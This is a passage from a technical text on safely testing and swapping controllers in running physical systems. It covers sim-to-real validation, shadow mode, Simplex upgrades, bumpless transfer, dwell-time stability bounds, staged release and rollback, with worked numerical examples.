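The team then ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation to map the whole range of gaits. The simulation had four regions of fast gaits, while the real robot seemed to have one, which partly overlapped one of the four. The simulator was least reliable when feet slipped or the robot was close to losing its balance. But many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality, so the simulator was useful as long as the search stayed in the right region.

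### Remedies for the reality gap

*Calibration* adjusts the simulator until its predictions match measurements from the plant. It works when the model has the right form and only its parameter values are wrong. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, cites a finding by Collins and colleagues that simulators reproduce a robot's control and geometry of motion well but are weaker on dynamic contact with objects. Adjusting a friction value will not fix a poor contact model. Another limitation is that calibration data come from the old controller, which may never have driven the plant into the states that the candidate will reach.

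The *randomised models* method tests each candidate on many versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction values or delays. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) explains that reality can be treated as one more large disturbance. A design that works despite large disturbances in simulation is therefore more likely to work in reality.

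Choosing what to vary in the simulation, and by how much, is difficult. Jakobi proposed hiding poorly modelled effects in noise so that a search could not rely on them, and this worked for a six-legged robot. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for deciding where to add the noise, and that the choice is particularly hard for walking robots. Too narrow a range of variation may leave out the real plant, but widening it too far tends to produce a slow, cautious controller. Varying a parameter such as friction also does not add an effect that is missing from every version of the model.

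Selection bias also affects tests in simulation. A controller optimised on 20 random models will usually perform better on those 20 than on new ones from the same range. Muratore and colleagues call this *simulation optimisation bias*. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* reports that they estimate a bound on this bias and use the bound to decide when training can stop.

A *penalty for poorly modelled behaviour* keeps the search in the region where the simulator is accurate. Mouret and colleagues use a version called the *transferability approach*. Every 20 generations, the program tests one gait on the real robot and compares its path with the simulated one. From these tests it learns to predict how well the simulation of any gait matches reality. The search then looks for gaits that are both fast and likely to transfer to the real robot. The prediction can be simple, because a few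 warning signs may be enough. For example, if the simulated robot bounces unrealistically high, its gait probably won't transfer.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that this method found a gait that covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m on the real robot. The method needed about ten real tests and did better than a search that ran entirely on the robot with 20 tests. The gait was slower than the best gaits on the real robot, which covered about 1.5 m. The method requires real trials of unproven candidates, which are too risky for a plant like the damaged drone. A traffic junction could collect similar data more safely by comparing the simulated and measured delays of plans it has already used.

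### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Recent measurements come mainly from robot arms with learned controllers, called *policies*, that turn camera images into movements. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports matching real and simulated trials with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for a policy trained on a single task. For a more general policy, it was 0.59 with four starting positions, but about −0.05 without the hardest one.

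The simulator could therefore distinguish a hard position from easy ones but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. A supervisor choosing between two good candidates has to predict similarly small differences, so a high correlation over a wide range of difficulty is little evidence that the simulator can guide that choice.

Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct the simulated scores:

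estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the matched trials

In an invented example, a policy averages 0.80 in 700 simulated trials. In 60 matched trials, it averages 0.75 in simulation and 0.55 on the robot, a difference of −0.20. Adding that difference to 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.60 for the real robot. The method also calculates a confidence interval. In tests where real and simulated scores had correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, it needed roughly 20 to 25% fewer real trials to produce an equally narrow interval. With a correlation of −0.05, it needed just as many. The correction helps only if the differences between matched scores vary less than the real scores. When real and simulated scores vary equally, that requires a correlation above 0.5.

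Other teams report closer agreement between simulated and real results. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four kinds of policy on three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network as the simulator, and its ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard from real robots, more so as the number of trials grew. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, on four tasks, but scores were slightly higher in simulation. The starting positions came from the simulator's training range, where it should be most accurate. Slightly inflated scores hardly affect a ranking, but they can let a candidate pass a fixed release threshold that it should have failed.

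The choice of simulator matters a great deal. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real robots, using five policies, nine tasks and 1,115 real trials. The tests changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. A rank correlation of 1 means the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real trials.

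| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it when the lighting and image quality changed. A good validation result for one kind of change therefore does not show that a simulator is reliable for others. The simulators were somewhat better at identifying the best policy than at ranking all of them, and identified it in 8 of the 11 comparisons. The real ranking is itself uncertain, because it is based on only five policies and five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

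Briefly training the policies in REALM before testing them there raised REALM's average rank correlation to 0.88. But the extra training changes the controller, so a supervisor using this method for a release decision would have to install the retrained version. Otherwise, the controller it installed would differ from the one it tested.

In eight of nine comparisons between two policies in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. In the ninth, one policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, and the other in 35% and 73.75%. The difference in real trials is small enough to be chance, so the wrong order matters less than the second policy's simulated success rate, which was twice its real one. A supervisor that required 70% success in simulation would have released that policy.

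### Shadow mode

Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing a new version of a policy from activating it on a robot. Shadow mode, which helped retrain the rover's network, can also serve as a final test after release and before activation. The candidate receives live measurements, and the supervisor records its commands without applying them.

Shadow mode is good at finding faults that simulations tend to leave out. The candidate may take too long to compute a command on the real processor, treat the sensor's radians as degrees, or crash when a measurement is missing. Engineers can also look at the moments when the candidate's commands differ most from the operating controller's. The test covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. By the earlier formula, seven days without a problem are still consistent with a fault on one day in three.

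Its main blind spot is that the candidate's commands never influence the measurements it receives. In an invented example, a plant's error x changes at each step by the command u:

x(next) = x + u

The operating controller applies u = −0.5x, which halves the error x at every step. The candidate would apply u = −2.2x. When x is 0.1, the two commands are −0.05 and −0.22, and the difference looks harmless. The operating controller keeps the error small, so the candidate's recorded commands stay small too. If the candidate controlled the plant, it would turn an error of x into −1.2x. The error would change sign and grow by 20% at each step, from 0.1 to about 3.8 after 20 steps.

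A simulation should catch this unless it has the wrong actuator strength. If the simulator assumes that commands have half their real effect, the candidate turns x into −0.1x in simulation and passes both tests, but then fails on the plant.

The supervisor can still detect the problem by also checking the simulator against the live data. When the operating controller sends −0.05, the plant moves by 0.05, but the simulator predicts 0.025. Correcting the simulator and repeating the test would reveal the candidate's fault. This check covers only the commands that the operating controller sends, and large commands may have effects that small ones do not.

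Shadow mode can also make a good candidate look bad. Many controllers add up past errors to remove a lasting offset. In shadow mode the candidate's commands don't reach the plant and so can't remove the offset. The sum keeps growing, and the commands become unrealistically large. An adaptive candidate has a similar problem if it learns from its own commands, because it attributes the plant's response to commands the plant never received. Engineers therefore have to limit such sums and either stop the learning or base it on the commands the plant received.

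After a fault, the fallback controller may be flying the damaged drone during the test. A candidate would then receive measurements only from hovering flight. The test would show that the candidate can run on the drone's computer and propose sensible commands for hovering, but the candidate would not be tested in a fast turn until after it was installed.

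## Installing a new controller while the system runs

A new controller that has passed its tests must still take over while the plant is running. The Simplex architecture was originally developed to address this problem, though it is now best known for guarding unverified controllers with a trusted fallback. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) recounts an anecdote about a factory whose researchers had improved a process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

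Critical systems often run the same program on three computers and use the output on which most of them agree. This redundancy did not solve the problem of upgrading a running system. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues call this the *upgrade paradox*.

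In one design, a lead computer controls the plant while the others check that the plant stays within its safety and performance limits, instead of comparing the computers' outputs. If most of them detect a violation, they replace the leader within twice the longest sampling period in the group. An upgraded computer can therefore lead even if its commands differ from those of the old version.

In one demonstration, Sha and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum with a single personal computer and invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran, even introducing bugs. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrates Simplex for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard chip-manufacturing step that uses an electrically excited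 gas to coat wafers with thin films. *Upgrading real-time control software in the field* (Sha, 2003) also considers attacks that could enter a system through an upgrade.

### The installation steps

Sha and colleagues replace a controller in four stages. The system creates the new unit, feeds it live inputs and any stored state, waits for its outputs to settle, and then turns the old output off and the new one on. With a timing check and a way back, the full sequence is:

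1. Load the new controller beside the old one, in its own area of memory.
2. Check that the processor can run both on time.
3. Transfer the old controller's state, or rebuild it from sensor readings.
4. Choose a moment that suits both the plant and the program.
5. Switch, so that only the new controller's commands reach the actuators.
6. Keep the old controller running and ready to resume.

In the 1995 design, the system may destroy the old unit as soon as the switch is complete. *Dynamic transfer among alternative controllers and its relation to antiwindup controller design* (Graebe and Ahlén, 1996) argues that a transfer should work in both directions and not require a steady plant, so that the old controller can return immediately if the new one destabilises the plant. This approach suits adaptive and learned controllers better, because their faults may take a while to appear.

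The timing check matters because the processor is busiest during the changeover, when it runs both controllers. Simplex uses *rate-monotonic scheduling*, which gives priority to the tasks that run most often. For independent tasks, this rule guarantees that every deadline is met if the total load stays below a threshold, which for three tasks is 3(2^(1/3) − 1), or about 78% of the processor's time.

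In an invented example, the old controller needs 1 millisecond of processor time in every 5, the new one needs 2 in every 5, and the supervisor needs 3 in every 8. The load is 57.5% before the upgrade and 77.5% afterwards, both below the 83% threshold for two tasks. During the changeover, both controllers run and the load is 97.5%. The processor isn't overloaded, but the supervisor still misses its first deadline because the controllers run from 0 to 3 milliseconds and again from 5 to 8, which leaves the supervisor only 2 of the 3 milliseconds it needs.

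When processor time runs short, the supervisor is the worst program to delay. Sha and colleagues suggest either comparing each program's processor time with an expected value or giving safety programs higher priority. If the supervisor has the highest priority and the old controller the next highest, only the new controller runs late, and the old one can keep controlling the plant. The engineer would then have to free some processor time before completing the upgrade.

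The switch also has to happen at a suitable point in the old program's execution. Sandia National Laboratories' *Real-time software upgrade*, a patent for industrial control software, describes running the old and new programs on the same data and switching when the old one reaches a critical point in its code. The end of a control cycle is a natural choice because the old program has then updated its variables and sent its command.

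### Bumpless transfer

Even a good controller can start badly if its internal state is wrong. Suppose a controller's output is its gain times the current error, plus an integral term that accumulates past errors. The old controller is outputting 6 when the new one takes over. The new one has a gain of 3, the error is 1 and its integral term is still 0, so it outputs 3. The command to the actuator halves in a single step, although the plant has not changed.

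*Bumpless transfer* sets the new controller's internal state so that its first output matches the old controller's last one. Here the calculation is

integral term = old output − new gain × error = 6 − 3 × 1 = 3

Copying the old controller's integral term would not have worked, because the output would have changed abruptly at the switch. Suppose the error is 1 and the old controller has a gain of 4 and an integral term of 2, so it outputs 4 × 1 + 2 = 6. A new controller with a gain of 3 and the same integral term would output 3 × 1 + 2 = 5.

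*Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) points out that engineers also have to prevent jumps when they change the parameters of a running controller. If the new controller's gain rises from 3 to 5 while the error is still 1, its output jumps from 6 to 8 unless the integral term falls to 1. A supervisor that only retunes a controller therefore needs bumpless transfer too.

*A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (2021) describes two ways to set the new controller's state. In *tracking*, the new controller runs before the switch and continually adjusts its state to the output that the plant actually receives. This prevents its integral term from growing without limit, as it can in shadow mode, but tracking needs time to settle. *Direct initialisation* computes the state at the moment of the switch from the current measurement and the old output, as in the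 example above, so it suits an urgent handover.

A controller with several internal variables is harder to initialise, because many combinations of values give the same first output. Suppose the output is the sum of two variables, one that halves at every step and one that stays constant. Starting them at 6 and 0 gives an output of 6, and so does starting them at 0 and 6. One step later, the output is 3 in the first case and still 6 in the second.

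*H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses one controller to maximise a turbine's power and another to follow a power target. Both run in parallel, and changing wind may require a switch between them. At a switch, the software chooses the incoming controller's state so that the input and output it would previously have had match the real ones as closely as possible.

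A method that relies on a model of the plant may choose the wrong state if the plant has changed or the supervisor has no good model of it. To avoid this, Cheong and Safonov, in *Bumpless Transfer for Adaptive Switching Controls*, divide the controller into slow and fast parts. They give simulation results and present the method as especially suitable for plants whose model is poor or not yet known.

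Repeated upgrades add another difficulty. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) describes a method that improves a controller in stages by adding parts to it. At each stage, the existing part keeps its internal state while the extended controller starts up. The method then replaces the extended controller with a simplified one, whose initial state comes from the signals recorded during the transition. This keeps the jump small at both the extension and the replacement.

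If the schedule allows, the supervisor can also wait to switch until the old and new controllers' outputs agree. *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) recommends this for local controllers in small power networks, because the new controller's signal may need time to follow the old one. After a fault, though, the old output may be wrong, and a new controller that matches it would start by repeating the bad command. The supervisor may then have to accept a jump or move quickly but smoothly to the correct output.

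Bumpless transfer concerns only the moments around one switch, so it does not guarantee that repeated switching is stable. It also has nothing to adjust if the controllers have no internal memory.

### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Kloos and Majumdar (2013), in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, give an example with an old controller that is safe and a new one that engineers prefer but have not fully verified. Each brings the plant to rest at zero when it runs alone. The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

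| Controller | dx₁/dt | dx₂/dt |
|---|---|---|
| Old | −0.01x₁ + x₂ | −x₁ − 0.01x₂ |
| New | −0.01x₁ + 2x₂ | −0.5x₁ − 0.01x₂ |

With the old controller, the state circles zero and slowly spirals inwards. With the new one, it follows a shrinking ellipse twice as wide as it is tall.

Badly timed switches can turn these two inward spirals into an outward one. Suppose the state starts 1 unit above zero. The new controller moves it a quarter turn to the side of its ellipse, about 2 units from zero. If the old controller takes over there, it moves the state along a circle to about 2 units below zero. The new controller then takes over again and moves the state to about 4 units from zero. Each half turn nearly doubles the distance, because the damping removes only about 3% in that time.

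In Kloos and Majumdar's simulation, the supervisor used the old controller only when a safety rule required it, and the new one otherwise. The new controller was active 75.4% of the time. The safety rule held throughout, but the state diverged. Bumpless transfer would not have helped, because both controllers multiply the current state by fixed numbers and have no memory to set when switching.

### The dwell-time bound

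The *dwell time* is how long a controller runs between two switches. If it is long enough, the plant settles more during that time than a switch can disturb it. Kloos and Majumdar use a general theorem on switched systems to calculate the required dwell time.

The calculation requires a *Lyapunov function* for each controller, a measure of the distance from the target that always shrinks while that controller is in charge. For the old controller it is V₀ = x₁² + x₂², and for the new one it is V₁ = x₁² + 4x₂². Differentiating either function along its own controller's motion gives

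dV/dt = −0.02 V

so the decay rate λ is 0.02 per second. After t seconds, V has shrunk by a factor of e^(−λt).

The state stays the same at a switch, but the measure changes from one function to the other, so its value can rise. μ is the largest factor by which the value can rise at a switch in either direction. V₁ can be up to four times V₀, so μ = 4. Halving V₁ gives x₁²/2 + 2x₂², which lies between half of V₀ and twice V₀, so μ falls to 2. Halving is allowed because the function still shrinks at the same rate.

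A stay of length τ followed by one switch multiplies the measure by at most μe^(−λτ). This is less than 1 if

τ > ln(μ)/λ = 0.693/0.02 ≈ 34.7 seconds

The supervisor can switch only once every π/4 seconds, so the bound is about 44.1 steps, which Kloos and Majumdar round up to 45. Without halving V₁, the bound would have been 69.3 seconds, or 89 steps.

The theorem requires an average stay of 45 steps, so some stays can be shorter if others are long enough to maintain that average. With this rule, the simulated plant became stable, but the new controller's share of the time fell from 75.4% to 6.3%.

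A better supervisor with the same average time between switches could not have increased that share much. The new controller can run for at most 7 steps before the safety rule forces a switch. A round trip between the controllers takes two switches, so it must last 90 steps on average, which limits the new controller to 7/90 of the time, or about 0.078. Kloos and Majumdar give this limit as 0.07, but they also report that their supervisor reached about 80% of it, which fits 0.078.

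### When safety and stability conflict

The safety rule may require an immediate switch to the old controller, while stability requires each controller to stay in charge for a long time. A fixed minimum dwell time for both controllers would force the supervisor to break one of these requirements. If the new controller had to stay in charge for 45 steps, it would violate the safety rule after at most 7 steps.

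Kloos and Majumdar resolve the conflict by always obeying the safety rule. The supervisor hands control to the old controller as soon as safety requires it, then keeps that controller running until the average is high enough. A simple version always waits 2 × 45 − 1 = 89 steps. A more efficient version also counts the new controller's steps, so after a stay of 7 steps it typically waits only about 83.

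This works because the old controller is safe for as long as it runs. A fallback such as a parachute or switching off an insulin pump could not cover the extra time. In this upgrade, however, the method leaves the new controller running only 6% of the time, which is hardly enough to justify installing it.

Engineers could instead design the new controller so that one Lyapunov function works for both controllers. Then μ is 1, so ln(μ) is 0 and the theorem allows switches at any average rate. This restricts the new controller and may reduce the improvement it offers. Analysing the actual switching pattern may also help, because the bound assumes that every switch comes at the worst moment.

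If a plant settles quickly, the supervisor can use the preferred controller for almost all of the time that the safety rule allows. Kloos and Majumdar also simulated a bicycle's steering, with a supervisor that could switch every millisecond and an average dwell time of 27 milliseconds. Without disturbances, the supervisor switched once and then kept the preferred controller. Under disturbances that repeated every 0.2 to 1 second, it used the preferred controller 71% to 82% of the time, which was at least 99.85% of the time that the safety rule allowed.

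But the bicycle's dwell time may be too short. The published values of λ = 17.85 and μ = 2.60 give a minimum of 54 milliseconds, about twice the figure Kloos and Majumdar state. They may have rescaled a Lyapunov function without updating μ. A 54-millisecond dwell time would still leave time for two switches in each 0.2-second disturbance cycle, so the low cost remains plausible.

### Switching when the dynamics are unknown

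The dwell-time formula requires a model of the plant, and a supervisor may not have one after the plant is damaged or conditions change. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) shows how to calculate the dwell time from data when the plant's dynamics are linear but unknown. The plant has several modes, and an outside agent announces the next one. The algorithm decides when to switch and which controller to use in each mode.

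Each mode starts with a fallback controller known to stabilise it. The algorithm records the plant's response and calculates a range of models that fit the data. Once it has enough data to certify a learned controller for every model in that range, it uses that controller the next time the plant enters the mode. The controller changes only when the plant switches modes. The algorithm also adds small random variations to the commands, because routine commands alone provide little information about the plant's dynamics.

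The required number of steps before the next switch is

(ln ρ + ln χ − ln α) / (−ln(1 − η))

Here η is the guaranteed fraction by which the current Lyapunov function shrinks at each step. The numbers ρ and χ describe how much the current and next Lyapunov functions can distort distances. The squared size of the state must shrink on average by the factor α between switches, apart from the effect of noise. Like ln(μ)/λ, the formula divides the possible growth at the switch by the rate of decay.

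Uncertainty lengthens the wait because the algorithm can guarantee less decay. In an invented example with ρ = χ = 2, α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the wait is 20 steps. If the data guarantee only η = 0.05, the wait increases to 41 steps.

The proof shows that the system stays safe with high probability, meaning that its state stays bounded in the required sense. The extra cost compared with an algorithm that knows the dynamics grows roughly as the number of switches to the power of 3/4, so after 10,000 switches the bound on this extra cost per switch is about a tenth of its initial level. Switches into higher-cost modes add a further cost that does not shrink in this way.

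The algorithm's assumptions limit its use after a fault. It needs a stabilising controller for every mode and an initial model that is already close to the true system, and damage may invalidate both. It also assumes that a switch can wait until the dwell time has passed, so it calculates how long to wait but does not help when the system must switch immediately for safety.

### Incompatible state

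A new controller can have the right control law and still misinterpret the data it inherits. In the bumpless-transfer example, suppose the old controller stores the raw sum of errors, 20, and multiplies it by 0.1 to get its integral term of 2. If the new controller uses the stored 20 as the integral term, its first output is 23 instead of 6.

Research on *dynamic software updating*, which changes programs without stopping them, addresses such problems. The Sandia patent cites work ranging from the 1983 system DYMOS to Kitsune, a 2012 tool for C programs. An update usually needs a safe point in the old program and a routine that converts its data to the new format. Correct conversion may not be enough for a controller. Converting 20 to 2 still gives an output of 5, so the supervisor also has to apply bumpless transfer.

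Some state, such as a learned model of the plant or the number of parcels on board, cannot be worked out from the last output, so the new controller has to receive it from the old one. If the old controller's parameters have drifted, copying them also copies the fault. Sha and colleagues mention letting the new controller observe the plant through its own inputs instead. This avoids copying corrupted values but takes longer, and the sensors may not reveal everything the controller needs.

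The transfer must also finish before the data become outdated. The hypothetical drone's controller issues a command every 5 milliseconds, so it completes eight cycles during a 40-millisecond copy. The software has to include the changes from those cycles, or the new controller will start from an old state. *The Importance, Design and Implementation of a Middleware for Networked Control Systems* (2009) reports a successful transfer on an inverted pendulum. About 30 seconds into the run, a second computer requested a better controller. The software saved the old controller's state and restored it in the new one quickly enough to keep the pendulum balanced, and the control then improved.

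### Half-finished tasks

A *discrete-event controller* issues commands such as "pick up the parcel" or "fly to the next stop" in response to events. Its state includes unfinished tasks, which can't be handed over by keeping an output smooth. A replacement that starts in its initial state might try to pick up a parcel that the drone is already carrying.

Macktoobian and Wonham (2022), in *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, allow a change only from a designated state. When a user requests a change, their method works backwards from that state to check whether the system is certain to reach it from the current state in a finite number of steps. If not, the request might wait forever. Their model has no clock, so even when the system is certain to reach the state, the method gives no limit on how long that will take.

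*Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* proposes computing a controller for the transition that guides the system to a state where the change can correctly occur. Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, extend this method to drone missions and test their system in real and simulated flights. Engineers describe the old mission, the new mission and a rule for the transition. A program then computes a controller that can take over at any point in the old mission. This controller determines when to stop following the old rules, when to reconfigure the software and when to start following the new rules, and guarantees that all three eventually happen.

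One example is a drone that carries three types of package between three places. While it is in the air, the operators add a fourth place and change the deliveries. They cannot know where the drone will be when the update arrives, or which packages it will be carrying, so the transition controller has a plan for every possible case. The drone must never fly empty, which can delay the change to the new deliveries.

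The transition rule also determines what happens to old obligations. By default, the old safety rules stay in force until the controller stops following them, but the obligation to complete old deliveries ends as soon as the new controller takes over. Otherwise, operators could never abort a delivery in an emergency. Engineers who want the drone to finish its old deliveries have to include that requirement in the transition rule. If they forget, the drone may leave a parcel undelivered even though the software has met every formal guarantee.

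In another example, a drone has to switch from patrolling to searching for a missing person. It must descend, turn its camera downwards and load an image-recognition module while the camera is not in use. A common transition rule requires the drone to satisfy either the old or the new mission at every moment. That rule may be impossible to meet if one mission requires a high altitude and the other a low one, so engineers need to specify what the drone may do on the way down.

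### Components with different versions

A plant often has several controllers that depend on one another. Feiler and Li (1998), in *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, use a laboratory system of two inverted pendulums that carry a rod between their tips. Each pendulum has a controller that keeps it upright, and a coordinator sends both controllers target positions to keep the pendulums aligned. Each of these three components has a safety, a normal and an upgraded version.

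If one pendulum switches to its safety controller, that controller balances the pendulum and ignores the target positions. The coordinator keeps sending them and the other pendulum keeps following them, so the two move out of alignment even though each component is working as its programmers intended. It would be better for the coordinator to make the other pendulum follow the one that is recovering.

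Three components with three versions each can be combined in 27 ways. The coordinator's normal and upgraded versions are both incompatible with a pendulum controller in its safety version, which rules out 10 of these combinations. Feiler and Li propose finding the incompatible combinations before the system runs, and a permitted route out of each one. The supervisor can then change the coordinator as soon as a pendulum controller changes, instead of waiting for the misalignment.

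Feiler and Li's analysis compares what each component supplies with what the next one requires. A position in centimetres must not reach a program that works in inches, and a controller designed for 50 measurements a second may become unstable if it receives fewer. In the pendulum system, successive target positions may differ by at most 5 centimetres. The analysis can detect only mismatches that engineers have described, so they rely on Simplex to catch the rest during operation.

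Sha and colleagues use a two-phase procedure to replace several units together. The system waits until all the new units have settled, then switches to all of them at once. If any switch fails, the system can automatically return to the old units. The computers' clocks limit how closely the switches coincide, and the components may also run at different rates. A pendulum controller that runs every 20 milliseconds and a coordinator that runs every 200 milliseconds start a cycle together only once every 200 milliseconds. Feiler and Li note that physical plants respond slowly enough to tolerate a brief mismatch, so the system can change its components one after another within a time limit.

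Returning to an old version can be harder than upgrading from it. Suppose a pendulum controller accepts 5-centimetre steps, and its upgrade accepts 10-centimetre steps as well. The upgrade can replace the old controller without any other change. But if engineers later upgrade the coordinator to send 10-centimetre steps, the old controller can't safely take over again until the supervisor restores the old coordinator, even though the old controller is still loaded and running.

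## Managing repeated changes: checks, rollback and approval

An upgraded coordinator can prevent rollback to an old pendulum controller, and other safeguards can weaken in ways that are harder to notice. Alarm thresholds, test data and neighbouring controllers depend on how the operating controller behaves, so a supervisor that regularly replaces controllers has to recheck them with each replacement.

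### Rechecking the monitor and the tests

The safety proof behind Simplex still holds when the operating controller changes, but the monitor's error rates may change. In the earlier cumulative-sum example, residuals with a standard deviation of 1 gave about one false alarm a day at a threshold of 11.8. If a new controller manoeuvres harder and the plant model fits those manoeuvres less well, the standard deviation could rise to 1.2. Siegmund's approximation would then give a false alarm about every 46 minutes.

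A gentler controller causes the opposite error. A weakened actuator affects the residual in proportion to the commands it receives. If the new controller's commands are half as large, a fault that shifted the mean residual by 1 now shifts it by 0.5. With the noise and threshold unchanged, the average detection delay grows from 2.4 to 17 seconds. An operator who sees no alarm may conclude that the replacement went well.

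After each controller replacement, engineers have to recalibrate a conformal threshold using fault-free flights under the new controller. Limiting false alarms to 1% of flights requires at least 99 such flights, or about ten weeks for a hypothetical drone that flies ten times a week. If the supervisor replaces the controller every month, the drone never has a valid threshold. Engineers can set a provisional threshold from simulated flights, but any errors in the simulator will affect it. They also have to inject faults again to find out which ones the monitor now misses.

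Test data go out of date in a similar way, because recordings contain only the states that earlier controllers visited. If each version is trained on its predecessor's recordings, the data can cover fewer states each time. For example, a hypothetical rover passes through narrow gaps between obstacles in 10% of its recorded runs. The next version avoids four-fifths of those gaps, so the share falls to 2%. A third version, trained on the new recordings, reduces it to 0.4%. The rover may lose the ability to drive through narrow gaps even as its average score rises with each version. As with forgetting, testing each version on the same set of old cases would reveal the loss.

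It also helps to write down what each learned component relies on. Zheng and colleagues propose a contract for each component that lists its assumptions, such as sensor quality, delays and operating conditions. The contract also lists the properties the component's outputs should have. They want engineers to keep these contracts under version control and revise them along with the model, its training data and the evidence from operation. After a replacement, an engineer could compare the old and new contracts to see which earlier tests no longer apply.

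### How risk accumulates

If each replacement has a probability p of being harmful, and replacements are independent, the chance of at least one harmful replacement among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, a value invented for illustration, the chance is 1% after 10 replacements, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. A total of 1,000 is realistic. Prothmann's controller for the Hamburg junction K7, using Webster's formula, still ran 38 searches on its third day, and at that rate it would produce 1,000 new plans in less than four weeks.

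To keep the total chance of harm below 1% over 1,000 replacements, p would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A team could hardly confirm a rate that low from its own record. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 3,000 replacements without harm to show even a rate of 1 in 1,000. Simulated runs of one candidate can't establish p either, because p describes the whole release process, including the simulator and engineers' mistakes.

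Replacements are rarely independent, since they usually pass through the same simulator. If 1,000 replacements each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful replacement would be 63%. At the other extreme, if a single simulator error had a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and would spoil every replacement, the chance of any harm would be only 0.1%, but all 1,000 replacements would be harmful if the error existed. The expected number of harmful replacements is one in both cases. A fleet that installs the same version on every machine is close to the second case, and its operators can learn little from a long clean record about how bad the first failure will be.

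### Limits on change and staged release

A team can rarely measure p, but it can decide how often to replace a controller, how large each change can be and how many machines receive the change at first.

A limit on the size of each change has to refer to a fixed, approved baseline as well as to the previous version. Suppose a rule allows each replacement to change a gain by at most 5%, and the gain starts at 10. Fifteen 5% increases would bring it to 20.8, past the stability limit of 20 in the earlier wind example. Also requiring the gain to stay within 30% of its approved value would cap it at 13. A small parameter change can still cause a large change in behaviour, so the limit should also cover measured quantities such as command size or the remaining stability margin.

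There should be enough time between controller replacements to notice the effects of one before making the next. Otherwise, when performance falls, nobody knows which version caused the drop.

*Staged release* means installing a new version on a few machines first and on the rest only after an observation period. In a hypothetical fleet, 200 drones each make ten flights a day, and a faulty version causes a failure once in 100 flights. The faulty version would cause about 20 failures on the first day if it were installed on every drone, but only about one every five days if it were installed on two.

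The same small first stage is poor at revealing rare faults. If the version fails once in 10,000 flights, two drones have less than a 3% chance of showing the problem in two weeks, and twenty drones have a 24% chance. The version will therefore most likely pass both stages, and the full fleet will then have a failure every five days. Staged release limits the damage from serious mistakes, but the monitor and the fallback must keep running after the last stage.

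The team should fix the observation period in advance. Suppose the old and new versions are equally good and the team compares their cumulative scores every evening for a week. The new version has a 50% chance of being ahead if the team checks only on the seventh day. If the team may release it on the first evening it leads, the chance rises to 79%, assuming that the daily differences are independent and symmetrical. The period should also cover the relevant operating conditions. A week in June covers weekdays and a weekend but not winter conditions, so a team that releases then may have to repeat part of the observation in December.

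Some machines should keep the old version during the trial, so that operators can compare both versions under the same conditions, such as a windy week. Operators of a single plant cannot make this comparison, but they can still release a new version for some operating conditions before others. For example, a traffic junction could at first use a new signal plan only between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., when a bad plan would delay fewer people and a technician is at work.

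### When rollback works and when it fails

*Rollback* returns the plant to an earlier controller version. It works well when the new version has introduced the fault, the plant has not changed, and the old controller is still compatible with the other components. The supervisor also needs a way to give the old controller correct state. Engineers can test all of this by rehearsing the rollback before the release, when discovering a missing conversion routine is much less disruptive than during a failure.

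A change in the plant can turn the old controller from a refuge into a hazard. In an invented example, each command u changes an error x by

x(next) = x + b u

where b is the actuator's strength. The old controller applies u = −1.2x. With b = 1, it turns an error of x into −0.2x, so the error dies out quickly. A maintenance crew then fits an actuator twice as strong, and the supervisor installs a controller that suits it. If a rollback restores the old controller, each step turns x into −1.4x and the error grows by 40%. The old version's long record of good service belongs to a plant that no longer exists.

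Lost state is a second cause of failure. A saved copy of a delivery drone's memory may list three parcels on board when the drone has since delivered two of them. Restoring the copy would send the drone back to addresses it has already served. The supervisor has to convert data about recent events to the old version's format, which is impossible if the new version never recorded something the old one needs.

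Rollback is also of little use if the old controller was replaced because of a fault. If a controller's gain has drifted to 19, just below the stability limit, the most recent saved version will have almost the same gain. A copy from several weeks earlier is safer, but its gain will start to drift again. Switching to the fallback controller is better in this case, because it keeps the plant safe without bringing back the problem.

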